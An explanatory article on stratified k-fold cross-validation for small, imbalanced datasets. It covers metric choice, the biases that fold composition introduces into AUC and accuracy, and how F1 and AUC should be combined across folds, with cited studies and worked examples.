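# Stratified k-fold cross-validation on small, imbalanced datasets, and how it can inflate reported generalisation

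## What does cross-validation estimate, and why is it used on small datasets?

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on cases not used to build it. The analyst divides a dataset into parts, trains a model on all the parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The average of the test scores is the estimate. In stratified cross-validation, each part has as nearly as possible the same proportion of each class as the whole dataset. This matters most when the dataset is imbalanced, meaning that one class is much rarer than the other, as sick patients are in a screening programme.

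Researchers with small, imbalanced datasets often rely on cross-validation, and the scores they report are sometimes higher than what the model later achieves. Whether a score is too high depends on what it estimates, which is easy to misunderstand.

The quantity everyone cares about is the generalisation error: the average loss of a model on new cases from the population where people will use it. Write f for the model, X for what it observes about a case, Y for the true outcome, and L for the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Then

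R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where E is the average over cases drawn at random from that population. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the whole population. The error on the training cases is a poor substitute, since the model has already adapted to them.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, uses the term "learning procedure" for everything that turns a dataset into a fitted model, including filling in missing values, rescaling, feature selection and tuning as well as the final fit. Cross-validation runs this procedure many times and gets a different model each time, so how good the procedure is becomes a separate question from how good any one of those models is.

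### Scoring a model when positives are rare

Our running example is a dataset of 100 patients, 10 of whom have a disease. A model labels each patient positive or negative. Patients with the disease are labelled either correctly as positive (true positives, TP) or incorrectly as negative (false negatives, FN). Patients without it are labelled either correctly as negative (true negatives, TN) or incorrectly as positive (false positives, FP). The usual metrics combine these four counts in different ways.

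The table compares two models on the 100 cases. One classifies every case as healthy. The other correctly identifies 6 of the 10 positives and produces 9 false positives.

| Metric | Definition | Always "healthy" | Finds 6, with 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 90% | 87% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 60% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 40% |
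| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and TN / (TN + FP) | 50% | 75% |

The useless model has the highest accuracy. It scores 90% because 90% of the cases are negative, and it would score 99% if only one case in a hundred were positive. The other metrics show that it is useless. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the model finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally regardless of their size, so a model that ignores its input gets 50%.

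Many models produce a risk score, which becomes a label only when someone chooses a threshold. Researchers often evaluate these models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The running example has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and the AUC is the fraction that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The always-healthy model gives everyone the same score, so all 900 pairs are tied and its AUC is 0.5, the value expected from random scores.

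AUC can also mislead, because a model can have a high AUC on a rare class even when most of its alarms are wrong. Baygin and colleagues construct two cohorts in which a model separates the classes equally well, with an AUC of 0.934 in both. At the same threshold, 94.4% of its alarms are correct when half the cases are positive, but only 47.2% are correct when 5% of cases are positive, because there are then nineteen negatives for every positive instead of one.

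### From one split to k folds

The simplest valid test is the hold-out split. The analyst sets aside a random part of the data, often 20%, trains the model on the rest, and scores it once on the part set aside. This works well with 100,000 independent cases, but in the running example it leaves only 20 test cases, of which about two are positive. Suppose exactly two are positive and the model's true sensitivity is 60%. The measured sensitivity can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 16%, 48% and 36% if the model finds each positive independently. So in more than a third of such tests, a model that misses 40% of positive cases on average would score 100% for sensitivity, even if the analyst made no error.

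k-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same cases by rotating the test role:

1. Divide the n cases at random into k parts of nearly equal size, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole learning procedure on the other k − 1.
3. Score the resulting model on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting the procedure afresh each time.
5. Average the k scores.
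6. Run the procedure once more on all n cases. This gives the model for actual use.

Let D be the dataset, Fᵢ the i-th fold, and A the learning procedure, so that A(D without Fᵢ) is the model trained on everything except that fold. If S(model, fold) is the score of a model on a fold, the cross-validated score is

CV = (1/k) × [ S(A(D without F₁), F₁) + … + S(A(D without Fₖ), Fₖ) ]

With five folds, the running example yields five models, each trained on 80 cases and tested on the other 20. All 10 positives now appear in a test set, so each additional missed positive lowers overall sensitivity by 10 percentage points, compared with 50 in the hold-out split.

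The last step of the list often confuses newcomers, who ask which of the k models to keep. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, answer that they should keep none of them. The k models are only for producing the score, and the model to use is the one trained on all the data.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) traces k-fold cross-validation to the statisticians Mervyn Stone, in 1974, and Seymour Geisser, in 1975. Stone's title, "Cross-validatory choice and assessment of statistical predictions", refers to two uses of the method, choosing among models and assessing the one chosen. Much of the later trouble with cross-validation comes from using the same folds for both.

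The usual argument for cross-validation has changed little since. Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding*, sort sentences from programmers' discussions into about a dozen types. Each of their two datasets has about 4,300 sentences, but the rarest type in one has only 18. They chose stratified 10-fold cross-validation because it uses every sentence for both training and testing, and because a single hold-out score depends heavily on how the data happened to be split. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for using five stratified folds: a single split may reflect "sampling luck as much as genuine model quality".

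That argument is sound except for the claim by Tamanna and colleagues that an unrepresentative test set can make a hold-out estimate biased as well as variable. A randomly drawn test set is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. The resulting error averages out over many splits, so it isn't bias. Ten-fold cross-validation does reduce one bias relative to an 80/20 split, because it trains each model on 90% of the data instead of 80%.

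Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared five-fold cross-validation with a fixed hold-out split on chest radiographs, 23% of them showing pneumonia, and on photographs of skin lesions, about 20% of them malignant or premalignant. Each run tried 50 settings of an image classifier and picked the one with the best validation AUC. Buturović then retrained the classifier with that setting on all the development images and compared the validation AUC with the retrained model's AUC on thousands of untouched images. With 100 development images, the gap between the two AUCs was smaller under cross-validation than under the hold-out split, by 0.116 for the radiographs and 0.109 for the skin lesions. With 3,000 images, this advantage shrank to 0.012 and 0.017.

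These differences are large for the smallest datasets. But each score is the best of 50 noisy scores from a search, so part of the hold-out's error is optimism from that selection, and the experiment does not separate it from ordinary noise. Cross-validation also did not reliably produce better classifiers. On the skin lesions, it took five times the computation and gave a better estimate of performance, but the final test AUCs differed by less than 0.01.

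Rotation uses all 100 cases for testing, but the score is not necessarily as reliable as one from 100 fresh cases. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, show that the two are equivalent if the procedure ignores its data and always returns the same rule. Cross-validation then tests one rule, with error rate p, on n independent cases. The mean squared error of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n, so for n = 100 and p = 10% the estimate is typically off by 3 percentage points.

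The k models learn from mostly the same training cases, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Nachum and colleagues prove that, for any procedure that minimises its error on the training set, the worst-case mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate is at least of order √k/n. They also construct procedures for which it is of order k/n, which is no better, up to a constant factor, than using a single hold-out fold of n/k cases. These results concern the least favourable population, and the error may be much smaller on ordinary datasets. But they show that cross-validation on 100 cases is not guaranteed in general to be as accurate as 100 independent tests.

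### Three possible targets

Suppose a clinic has run five-fold cross-validation on its 100 patients, found an error rate of 15%, and trained a final model on all 100. The 15% could be an estimate of at least three things:

- the final model's error, meaning the error rate of the one model the clinic now has;
- the full-size average, meaning the error rate that the procedure would give on average over many datasets of 100 patients from the same population;
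- the fold-size average, meaning the same average over datasets of only 80 patients, the number that each fold's model actually trained on.

The clinic wants to know how well its own model performs. A researcher comparing learning procedures has more use for the average performance of models trained on datasets of the full size. Strictly, cross-validation estimates the average for datasets the size of the folds' training sets, which O'Connell and Speiser define as the expected score on a held-out case when the procedure trains on a dataset of that size. For the AUC with stratified folds, they also fix the number of cases in each class, so the target in the running example is the expected AUC of a model trained on 8 positives and 72 negatives.

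Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's true error, given the observed features. In this case, the score provides no information about that particular model's error beyond what the features already provide.

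The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the model's estimated coefficients. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted line. By a classical result, the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting, so the cross-validated error carries no information about the true error.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a second dataset that has the same features but freshly drawn outcomes. Its cross-validated error would estimate the error of the model fitted to the first dataset just as well as the first dataset's own cross-validated error does. If the clinic's model is, by luck, better or worse than its procedure usually produces, cross-validation will not show it. The score is a better estimate of the full-size average than of the final model's error.

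The theorem applies to least squares, and most work on rare classes uses other methods. For logistic regression, a standard model for two-class outcomes, Bates and colleagues have simulations but no proof. In these simulations, the cross-validated error correlated weakly with the final model's error, but it was still a slightly more precise estimate of the average error than of the final model's error. They report a similarly weak correlation for regularised models, which penalise large coefficients. The distinction between the two errors matters most for datasets with few cases and many features. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of cases grows, the two errors converge faster than the estimate becomes precise.

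A hold-out split would not necessarily serve the clinic better. It tests one particular fitted model, but a small dataset does not have enough data to hold out. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that judging a fitted model is easy when enough held-out data remain, whereas judging a procedure from limited data is fundamentally hard.

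Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, ran simulations with 150 cases and 50 features. They trained a model on part of the data, then checked whether its true error was closer to its own score on the remaining cases or to the average score over 40 random splits, which mostly describes other models. The average was closer when the test part was small, and the model's own score was closer when the test part was large. An average over similar models differs slightly from the error of any one of them, but a score from a handful of cases is so noisy that it does worse.

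Pan and colleagues then combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. On bicycle-rental records, with 80 cases for training and 220 for testing, the combined estimate missed the model's true squared error by 1,925 on average, about 6% less than either the single split (2,050) or ordinary cross-validation (2,040). This improvement applies to a model trained on part of the data, whereas the clinic's model is refitted to all 100 patients, which leaves no unused cases to test it on.

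### Why a leakage-free score tends to run low

Cross-validation tends to have a slight pessimistic bias, meaning that it underestimates the average performance of models trained on the full number of cases. The models inside cross-validation train on fewer cases than the final model does, and most procedures do better with more data. This holds if there is no leakage, that is, if the test cases have not influenced the models they test.

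Simulations by Bates and colleagues show how much training on fewer cases raises the estimated error. In one simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, logistic regression trained on all 100 cases had an average error of 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 cases, gave 30.4% on average, and an 80/20 hold-out split gave 33.3%. In a harder version of the problem, where even the best possible model is wrong a third of the time, the three figures were 39.1%, 39.6% and 40.1%. Elsewhere in their classification experiments, cross-validation overstated the error by between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. In the first simulation, the hold-out split also gave confidence intervals more than twice as wide as those from cross-validation, although the cross-validation intervals are narrower than they should be.

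The size of the bias depends on how quickly the procedure is still improving with more data at the given sample size, which nobody knows in advance. Tsamardinos and colleagues expect the bias to be larger when the dataset is small or one class is rare, because a few extra cases then help the most. This is plausible for the running example. Each model trains on 8 positives with five folds and 9 with ten folds, while the final model trains on all 10. Losing one or two of those positives may hurt performance much more than losing the same share of the negatives. But Bates and colleagues did not test this expectation in their simulations, where the two classes were about equally common.

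Using more folds reduces the bias from training on fewer cases, because each model then trains on nearly the whole dataset. For a simple model with few features, this bias is small compared with the chance error. It can be considerable for methods that select a few useful features from a great many, since these may behave quite differently when trained on 80 cases than on 100. A few procedures do not improve with more data, and for them the argument for this bias fails.

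For a typical procedure, though, smaller training sets make the cross-validated score worse on average, so they cannot explain why scores from small datasets are sometimes much better than later performance. That happens either by chance or because the test cases influenced the model or the choice of which score to report.

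## What does stratifying the folds change, and does it inflate scores by itself?

Stratifying the folds makes them more alike and, in practice, mostly corrects an error that makes weak models look worse than they are. It might look like leakage, which can inflate scores by letting test cases influence the model, because the analyst uses the labels of all the cases, including the test cases, to divide them. The main drawback is that the score then applies to the sample's class ratio, which may differ from the ratio where people will use the model.

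### How to build stratified folds

The algorithm deals out each class separately, like a pack of cards:

1. Put the cases of one class in random order.
2. Deal them one at a time into folds 1 to k, going back to fold 1 after fold k.
3. Do the same with the next class, starting at the fold after the one that received the last case.
4. Continue until every case has a fold.

The number of cases of each class then differs by at most one between folds, and so does the total size of the folds. Baygin and colleagues write the goal as a tolerance. For every class and every fold,

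| (class cases in the fold / fold size) − (class cases in the dataset / dataset size) | ≤ δ

where δ is the largest discrepancy that the analyst accepts. It can be zero only if k divides the number of cases in each class. The running example has 10 positives and 90 negatives, so ten folds get exactly one positive and nine negatives each. With 12 positives, two of the ten folds would get two. With 7 positives, three folds would get none, because a class needs at least k cases to appear in every fold.

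Without stratification, the composition of the folds depends on chance. The table shows the probabilities for one fold of 10 patients from the running example, and what is left for training.

| Positives in the fold | Probability | Share of positives in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 11.1% (10 of 90) |
| 1 | 40.8% | 10.0% (9 of 90) |
| 2 | 20.2% | 8.9% (8 of 90) |
| 3 or more | 6.0% | 7.8% or less |

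On average, about three of the ten folds have no positive, so their sensitivity and AUC are undefined. The chance that all ten folds get exactly one positive is 10¹⁰ divided by the number of ways to choose 10 patients out of 100, which is about 0.0006. Using five folds of 20 patients reduces the problem, but each fold still has a 9.5% chance of containing no positive.

### Why ordinary folds can make a model look worse than chance

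The more positives a test fold has, the fewer remain for training. If a dataset has n cases, n₁ of them positive, and a test fold has m cases, t of them positive, then the share of positives in the training set is (n₁ − t)/(n − m). This share falls linearly with t, so when folds are the same size but differ in their number of positives, the shares of positives in the training and test sets have a correlation of exactly −1. The share among new patients from the clinic would have no such relationship with the training data.

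Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995) gives an example of how cross-validation can misestimate accuracy. The iris dataset has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. A procedure that ignores the features and always predicts the most common species in its training set should be right a third of the time. Kohavi evaluated it with leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case, and got an accuracy of 0%. Removing one flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the procedure always predicts a wrong species. Every fold has the same score, so the standard deviation across folds is also zero and the estimate looks perfectly stable.

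A rare class usually protects accuracy from this problem. In the running example, negatives are the majority whichever patient the analyst leaves out, so the always-healthy model still gets 90%. But analysts often give positives extra weight to keep the model from ignoring them, and this can bring the problem back. Suppose each positive counts nine times, so that both classes have a total weight of 90. Leaving out a positive lowers the positives' weight to 81, so a procedure that ignores the features predicts "negative". Leaving out a negative lowers the negatives' weight to 89, so the procedure predicts "positive", and it is therefore wrong for all 100 patients. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found a milder form of this bias in simulations with a weighted classifier at every class ratio they tried.

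The AUC can go wrong even without weights. Parker and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal score for a case with features x:

log odds of being positive = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] + log [ π₁ / π₀ ]

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how common the features x are among positives and negatives, and π₁ and π₀ are the class proportions, which a model has to estimate from its training set. If the features are uninformative, the first term is close to zero and the second term determines the score.

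One fold in the table has no positives and another has three. A model without useful features gives everyone in the first fold a risk of 11.1% and everyone in the second a risk of 7.8%. If the analyst pools the scores from all folds into one ranking, the ten healthy patients in the first fold rank above the three sick patients in the second. Everyone within a fold gets the same shift, so calculating the AUC for each fold and averaging the results avoids the bias. This is impossible with leave-one-out cross-validation, because each fold contains a single case, which has no AUC.

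In simulations with 10-fold cross-validation on random data, Parker and colleagues saw pooled AUCs below 0.3, whereas an unbiased evaluation would average 0.5. The bias was larger when the classes were imbalanced. It shrank as the features became more informative, because the first term of the equation then matters more.

Parker and colleagues also found the bias in real data, using measurements of 5,952 genes from 98 breast cancer patients. When they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, one type of classifier still had an AUC far enough below 0.5 that someone might mistake it for a real signal. An analyst who decided the classifier had the direction backwards and reversed its scores would report a good AUC for pure noise.

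Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, constructed a model that gets a perfect score from the bias alone. It ignores the features and outputs the negative of the average training label. In the running example, leaving out a positive gives a training average of 9/99, and leaving out a negative gives 10/99. Every positive therefore gets a score of −0.091 and every negative gets −0.101. The model ranks all 900 positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. This is real leakage, because the test case's label determines the training average.

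Nobody would use such a model, but it shows how much the composition of the training set can reveal. In unstratified simulations with 250 to 300 cases, 10% of them positive, its AUC was still 0.88 when each fold had four cases. With 100 cases per fold, its AUC averaged 0.55 across the class ratios tested.

Ordinary models tend to predict values close to the average of their training labels. Austin and colleagues found that logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation on random data with 20 features. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48, because their predictions depended less on the overall proportion of each class.

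This bias can also distort the choice of model. In one simulation by Parker and colleagues, the better of two classifiers scored below the worse one on unstratified folds over a range of class ratios. A classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class average, regardless of how common each class is, showed no significant bias, so a comparison on unstratified folds would unfairly favour it.

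The preprint of the later paper, Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2024), gives a more extreme example in a logistic regression that predicts complications of cancer immunotherapy. Some of the settings with the strongest penalties on large coefficients had an AUC of 0 under leave-one-out cross-validation. When every training set had the same class proportions, those settings had an AUC of 0.845, the highest of any tested. An analyst tuning the model by leave-one-out would have rejected them and chosen weaker penalties.

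### When the classes do not divide evenly

If every training set has the same class ratio, the ratio gives no information about the test labels. Austin and colleagues confirmed this on random data with stratified folds of five cases. When 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of cases were positive, each fold could match the dataset's ratio exactly, and logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.50. When 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were positive, exact matching was impossible and the AUCs were all below 0.45. At 10%, an exact match would require half a positive case in each fold, so some folds get one and others none.

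Folds described as stratified can therefore still have some of the bias. Parker and colleagues consider 30 cases in two equal classes. With ten folds, each fold has three cases, which cannot be split equally between the classes, and in their simulations even this small mismatch lowered the pooled AUC. In the running example, the classes divide evenly into ten folds but not into twenty. An analyst with 12 positives and 108 negatives could use six folds instead of ten to keep the split even, though each model would then be trained on fewer cases.

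Another remedy is to trim the training sets. Parker and colleagues proposed building stratified folds, finding the smallest number of cases of each class in any training set, and then randomly deleting surplus cases from the other training sets until they all match that number for each class. No training set loses more than one case per class.

Austin and colleagues' remedy, rebalanced leave-one-out cross-validation, removes one training case from the class opposite to the test case's. For two classes, this rule is the same as Parker and colleagues' balanced leave-one-out, published 18 years earlier. The later paper also extends it to numerical outcomes, where the correction is only approximate, and tests it on many more datasets. On random data, rebalancing brought the AUC of both the artificial model and logistic regression back to about 0.5.

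Austin and colleagues cut 49 real classification datasets down to 50 cases each and found that rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were largest on difficult tasks, and models that already had an AUC near 1 hardly changed. In four analyses based on published studies, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021, so the correction would not have altered the conclusions much. The large errors occur when leave-one-out cross-validation is used on a weak or heavily penalised model.

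Trimming also has a drawback that both groups consider small. In the running example, rebalanced leave-one-out trains every model on 9 positives and 89 negatives. Whenever the test case is negative, the analyst must therefore discard one of the ten positives. For a rare class, this loses some of the advantage of leave-one-out. Stratified 10-fold cross-validation also trains on 9 positives, with 81 negatives, and requires training 10 models instead of 100.

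### Is the higher score inflated?

Switching from ordinary to stratified folds often raises the score, but Kohavi's results suggest that this corrects an underestimate rather than inflating the score. Kohavi used real datasets large enough to estimate the true accuracy from cases outside the sample, and found that ordinary cross-validation was too pessimistic, especially with few folds. For a decision-tree program, stratification raised the estimated accuracy on a soybean dataset by 7 percentage points with two folds and 1.1 points with five, and on a vehicle dataset by 2.8 and 1.9 points. Kohavi concluded that stratified estimates were less biased, and recommended stratified 10-fold cross-validation for choosing among models. Baygin and colleagues warn against treating this as a universal rule, since the right number of folds depends on the dataset and the learner.

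An estimate can also be valid when the labels are used to form the folds. In O'Connell and Speiser's theory, the folds may depend on the labels when the metric is the AUC, provided they do not otherwise depend on the features. But the quantity that stratified folds estimate depends on the number of positives in the sample. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 5 and 16 of them. A model trained on 5 may be much worse than one trained on 16, and stratified folds from a single sample do not show this variation.

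Fixing the class ratio does make the estimate optimistic in one situation. Suppose that half the population is positive, and a procedure always predicts the more common class in its training set. Its true accuracy is 50%. In a random sample of 100 cases, the larger class has about 54 cases on average. Stratified folds give almost every training and test set the same majority class as the sample, so the cross-validated accuracy averages about 54%. Ordinary folds average exactly 50% over many samples, because samples with nearly equal classes produce very low scores that offset the high ones.

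This is consistent with Kohavi's iris example, in which the class sizes were equal by design. It means stratified folds estimate accuracy for future cases with the same class ratio as the sample. The 4-point error disappears in the running example, because negatives will be the majority in any plausible sample. Where it does occur, it is small compared with the effects of serious leakage.

A more practical concern is that prevalence may be different where people use the model, and precision falls as positives become rarer. In the running example, every stratified fold has a prevalence of 10%, so the folds may give similar precision scores that the model will not match where positives are rarer. The same is true of any dataset in which researchers deliberately collected extra positives. Ordinary folds would not solve this, since their prevalence only varies randomly around that of the full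 dataset.

### Steadier folds, but no more positives

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the benefits of stratification with a dataset of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. Twenty unstratified hold-out splits, each with 18 test cases, average 87.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Twenty runs of stratified five-fold cross-validation average 88.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard deviation of sensitivity falls from 18.7 points to 4.3. One hold-out split has 94.4% accuracy but only one positive test case, so it gives almost no information about sensitivity.

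These numbers are fixed teaching examples, not simulation results. The comparison also changes two things at once. Each hold-out split tests 18 cases, while each run of cross-validation tests all 120.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of stratification from the effect of testing every case. In Baygin and colleagues' representative cross-validation run, the models get 12 of the 20 positives and 94 of the 100 negatives right. With these results fixed, accuracy on 18 cases drawn at random has a standard deviation of about 7.0 points. Drawing exactly 3 positives and 15 negatives reduces it to about 6.5. In this example, stratification alone therefore makes accuracy only slightly steadier, and most of the improvement comes from testing every case.

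*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared the two kinds of split more directly, using a benchmark of tissue images with 400 training images per model. For three neural networks, the variance without stratification was between 0.75 and 1.33 times the variance with it, and every confidence interval included 1, the value for no difference. But in one comparison, which used a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the average of 20 unstratified splits had 2.8 times the variance of a single stratified split, although the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 10.5). The two classes in this benchmark are about equally common, so its splits rarely contain too few of either. The benefit should be greater when an unstratified fold could easily have no positives.

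Stratification ensures that each fold has its share of positives, but it doesn't increase their total number. With ten folds, the running example has one positive per fold, so each fold's sensitivity is either 0% or 100%. The overall sensitivity still depends on the same ten patients.

### Balancing the features as well

Two folds with the same number of positives can still contain very different patients. By chance, one might get mostly older patients with advanced disease. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, in *A Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift*, found that the method of forming folds affects how much the features of training and test cases differ, and that poor methods can make the performance estimate less accurate.

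*Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (Spezia, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza, 2025) describes several methods that try to spread similar cases across the folds. Distribution-balanced stratification puts a random case in one fold and the nearest unassigned case of the same class in the next, and continues until it has placed the whole class. A later version takes a random case and its k − 1 nearest neighbours of the same class, and puts each in a different fold. Cluster-based methods group similar cases, then divide each group among the folds. The paper's own method does the grouping within each class, so it also balances the classes across the folds.

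Spezia and colleagues compared plain stratification with two versions of their cluster-based method on ten imbalanced datasets, using four types of classifier and the F1 score. With ten folds, plain stratification had the smallest bias in 30 of the 40 combinations of dataset and classifier, and it was also the fastest. With two folds, it had the smallest bias in only 11, against 18 for one of the cluster-based versions, but the overall differences in bias were not statistically significant. On ten balanced datasets, they found no significant differences with either number of folds.

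The result for ten folds may be somewhat too favourable to plain stratification. The true score is unknown for real datasets, so Spezia and colleagues used the average of 100 stratified hold-out splits in its place. Those splits use the same sampling principle as plain stratification, so an error common to both would not show up as bias.

Feature balancing could inflate scores, because it deliberately puts similar cases in different folds. Each test case is then likely to have a close match in the training set, whereas a new patient may not. O'Connell and Speiser's theory also does not cover such folds, because they depend on the features. However, in the two-fold experiments on imbalanced data, plain stratification tended more towards overestimates than feature balancing did, so there is little evidence that feature balancing inflates scores in practice.

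When a class is very rare, balancing the features across folds as well as the classes often adds little. With ten positives and ten folds, any method that balances the classes puts one positive in each fold and trains each model on the other nine, so balancing the features can only rearrange the negatives. With five folds, it can also determine which two positives share a fold, but this matters little compared with having only ten positives. Plain stratification is the sensible default for such datasets, ideally with a number of folds that divides the number of positives evenly.

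## How should fold scores be combined when positives are rare?

To compute F1, analysts should sum the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all folds and apply the formula once. For AUC, they should usually score each fold separately and average the results. When each fold has only one or two positives, the choice of method can greatly change the reported score, even with the same predictions.

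### One set of predictions, three F1 scores

Suppose we divide the running example into ten stratified folds, each with one positive and nine negatives. In five folds, the model finds the positive and raises one false alarm. In the other five, it labels everyone healthy and misses the positive.

Each of the first five folds has a precision of 1/2, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. In the other five, F1 is 0, because there are no true positives and one false negative. Precision is 0/0 in these folds, and therefore undefined, because the model made no positive predictions. An analyst could report any of these:

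- the mean of the ten F1 scores, which is 0.33;
- F1 from the pooled counts of 5 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives, which is 10/20 = 0.50;
- the mean F1 after dropping the folds with undefined precision, which is 0.67.

The highest of these scores belongs to a model that misses half of the patients with the disease. Dropping folds hides this, because all five missed patients are in the dropped folds.

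Sensitivity is 50% and accuracy is 90% whether the analyst averages or pools, because their denominators, the number of positives and the number of cases, are the same in every fold. The denominator of F1 varies because it also depends on how many positive predictions the model makes. Averaging and pooling can also give different accuracies if the folds differ in size. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, with one fold of 10 cases and another of 90, averaging gives an accuracy of 85% and pooling gives 81%.

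In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz (2010) compared five ways of combining F1 across folds by simulating ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases. They fixed a classifier's true precision and sensitivity at the same value, which is then also its true F1, and drew the number of true and false positives in each fold at random, without training any models. They repeated this a million times, with between 1% and 25% of cases positive.

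The table applies the five methods to the example above and to one of Forman and Scholz's settings, which has 10 positives among 1,000 cases, stratified folds and a true F1 of 0.80. They present the biases as graphs, so the last column is calculated directly from their design.

| Method | Ten-fold example | Expected score when true F1 is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the folds' F1 scores, undefined precision counted as 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
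| F1 from mean precision and mean sensitivity, undefined precision counted as 0 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the folds' F1 scores, folds with undefined precision dropped | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| F1 from mean precision and mean sensitivity, folds with undefined precision dropped | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| F1 from pooled counts | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Only pooling the folds' predictions before computing F1 gives an almost unbiased score. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gives a pessimistic result because F1 rises most steeply near zero true positives, so losing one true positive lowers a fold's score by more than gaining one raises it. Dropping folds gives an optimistic result because the dropped folds are ones where the classifier failed.

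With 5% positives, undefined precision is rare and the biases are much smaller. The mean of the folds' F1 scores is slightly too low, and F1 computed from mean precision and mean sensitivity is more than 1% too high. All the biases tend to grow as the classifier gets worse. They can be much larger without stratification, because some folds may have no positives.

These are average biases, and a single dataset can show the opposite bias. Forman and Scholz trained a linear classifier to find the 15 articles on one topic among 1,504 news articles. It found 14 of the 15 but raised 19 false alarms, 13 of them in one of the four folds. Pooling gave an F1 of 58%, averaging F1 across folds gave 69%, and computing F1 from the average precision and sensitivity gave 73%. Averaging gave higher scores because the fold with most of the false alarms counted for only a quarter of the average.

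Forman and Scholz recommend pooling the counts, and their argument is convincing for F1. They also point out that averaging with zeros can distort comparisons between models, because it favours models that produce more false positives over those that sometimes predict no positives in a fold. However, they assume in their simulation that every fold's model is equally good, which is rarely true of real models. Pooling also can't compensate for having few positives. In the setting in the table, pooled F1 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so scores of 0.70 and 0.90 would both be unremarkable.

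### Why the AUC is different

The AUC depends on how cases rank against each other, and pooling ranks together cases scored by different models. One fold's model may give generally higher scores than another's, even if both rank their own test cases well. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, with 38 positives and four stratified folds, the fold AUCs were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%. They averaged 92%, but the AUC of the pooled scores was only 80%.

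Imperfect stratification can push a pooled AUC below 0.5, as explained in the previous section. Parker and colleagues describe a second effect, in which random differences between the models' scores pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5. Both effects usually make a useful model look worse, but they don't matter in the clinic, where a single final model will score every patient.

Averaging avoids these errors, but it uses fewer comparisons. With ten folds, the running example has 9 positive-negative pairs in each fold, or 90 of the 900 in the whole dataset. Pooling uses all 900, but 810 of them compare scores from different models. When a fold has only one positive, its AUC is the share of the nine negatives that rank below that patient, so a change of one rank can move the AUC by 11 percentage points.

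Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, took small samples from large clinical datasets and compared estimates of each model's AUC with its AUC on the remaining data. For samples with 15 or 16 cases of Down syndrome and about 66 controls, they found no significant bias in the average from ten-fold cross-validation. But when they repeated the procedure 50 times on one such sample with different random folds, the average ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. Averaging each estimate over 20 random divisions narrowed the range to 0.869 to 0.901.

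The choice matters less when the folds are well balanced and the models' scores are comparable. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on eye movements, used both kinds of AUC to measure the effects of altering the data. The two estimates of each effect differed by a median of 0.002 and at most 0.051, and the pooled estimates had confidence intervals about 10% narrower. However, these are estimates of changes in AUC, so a bias that affected the AUC equally before and after the data were altered would cancel out.

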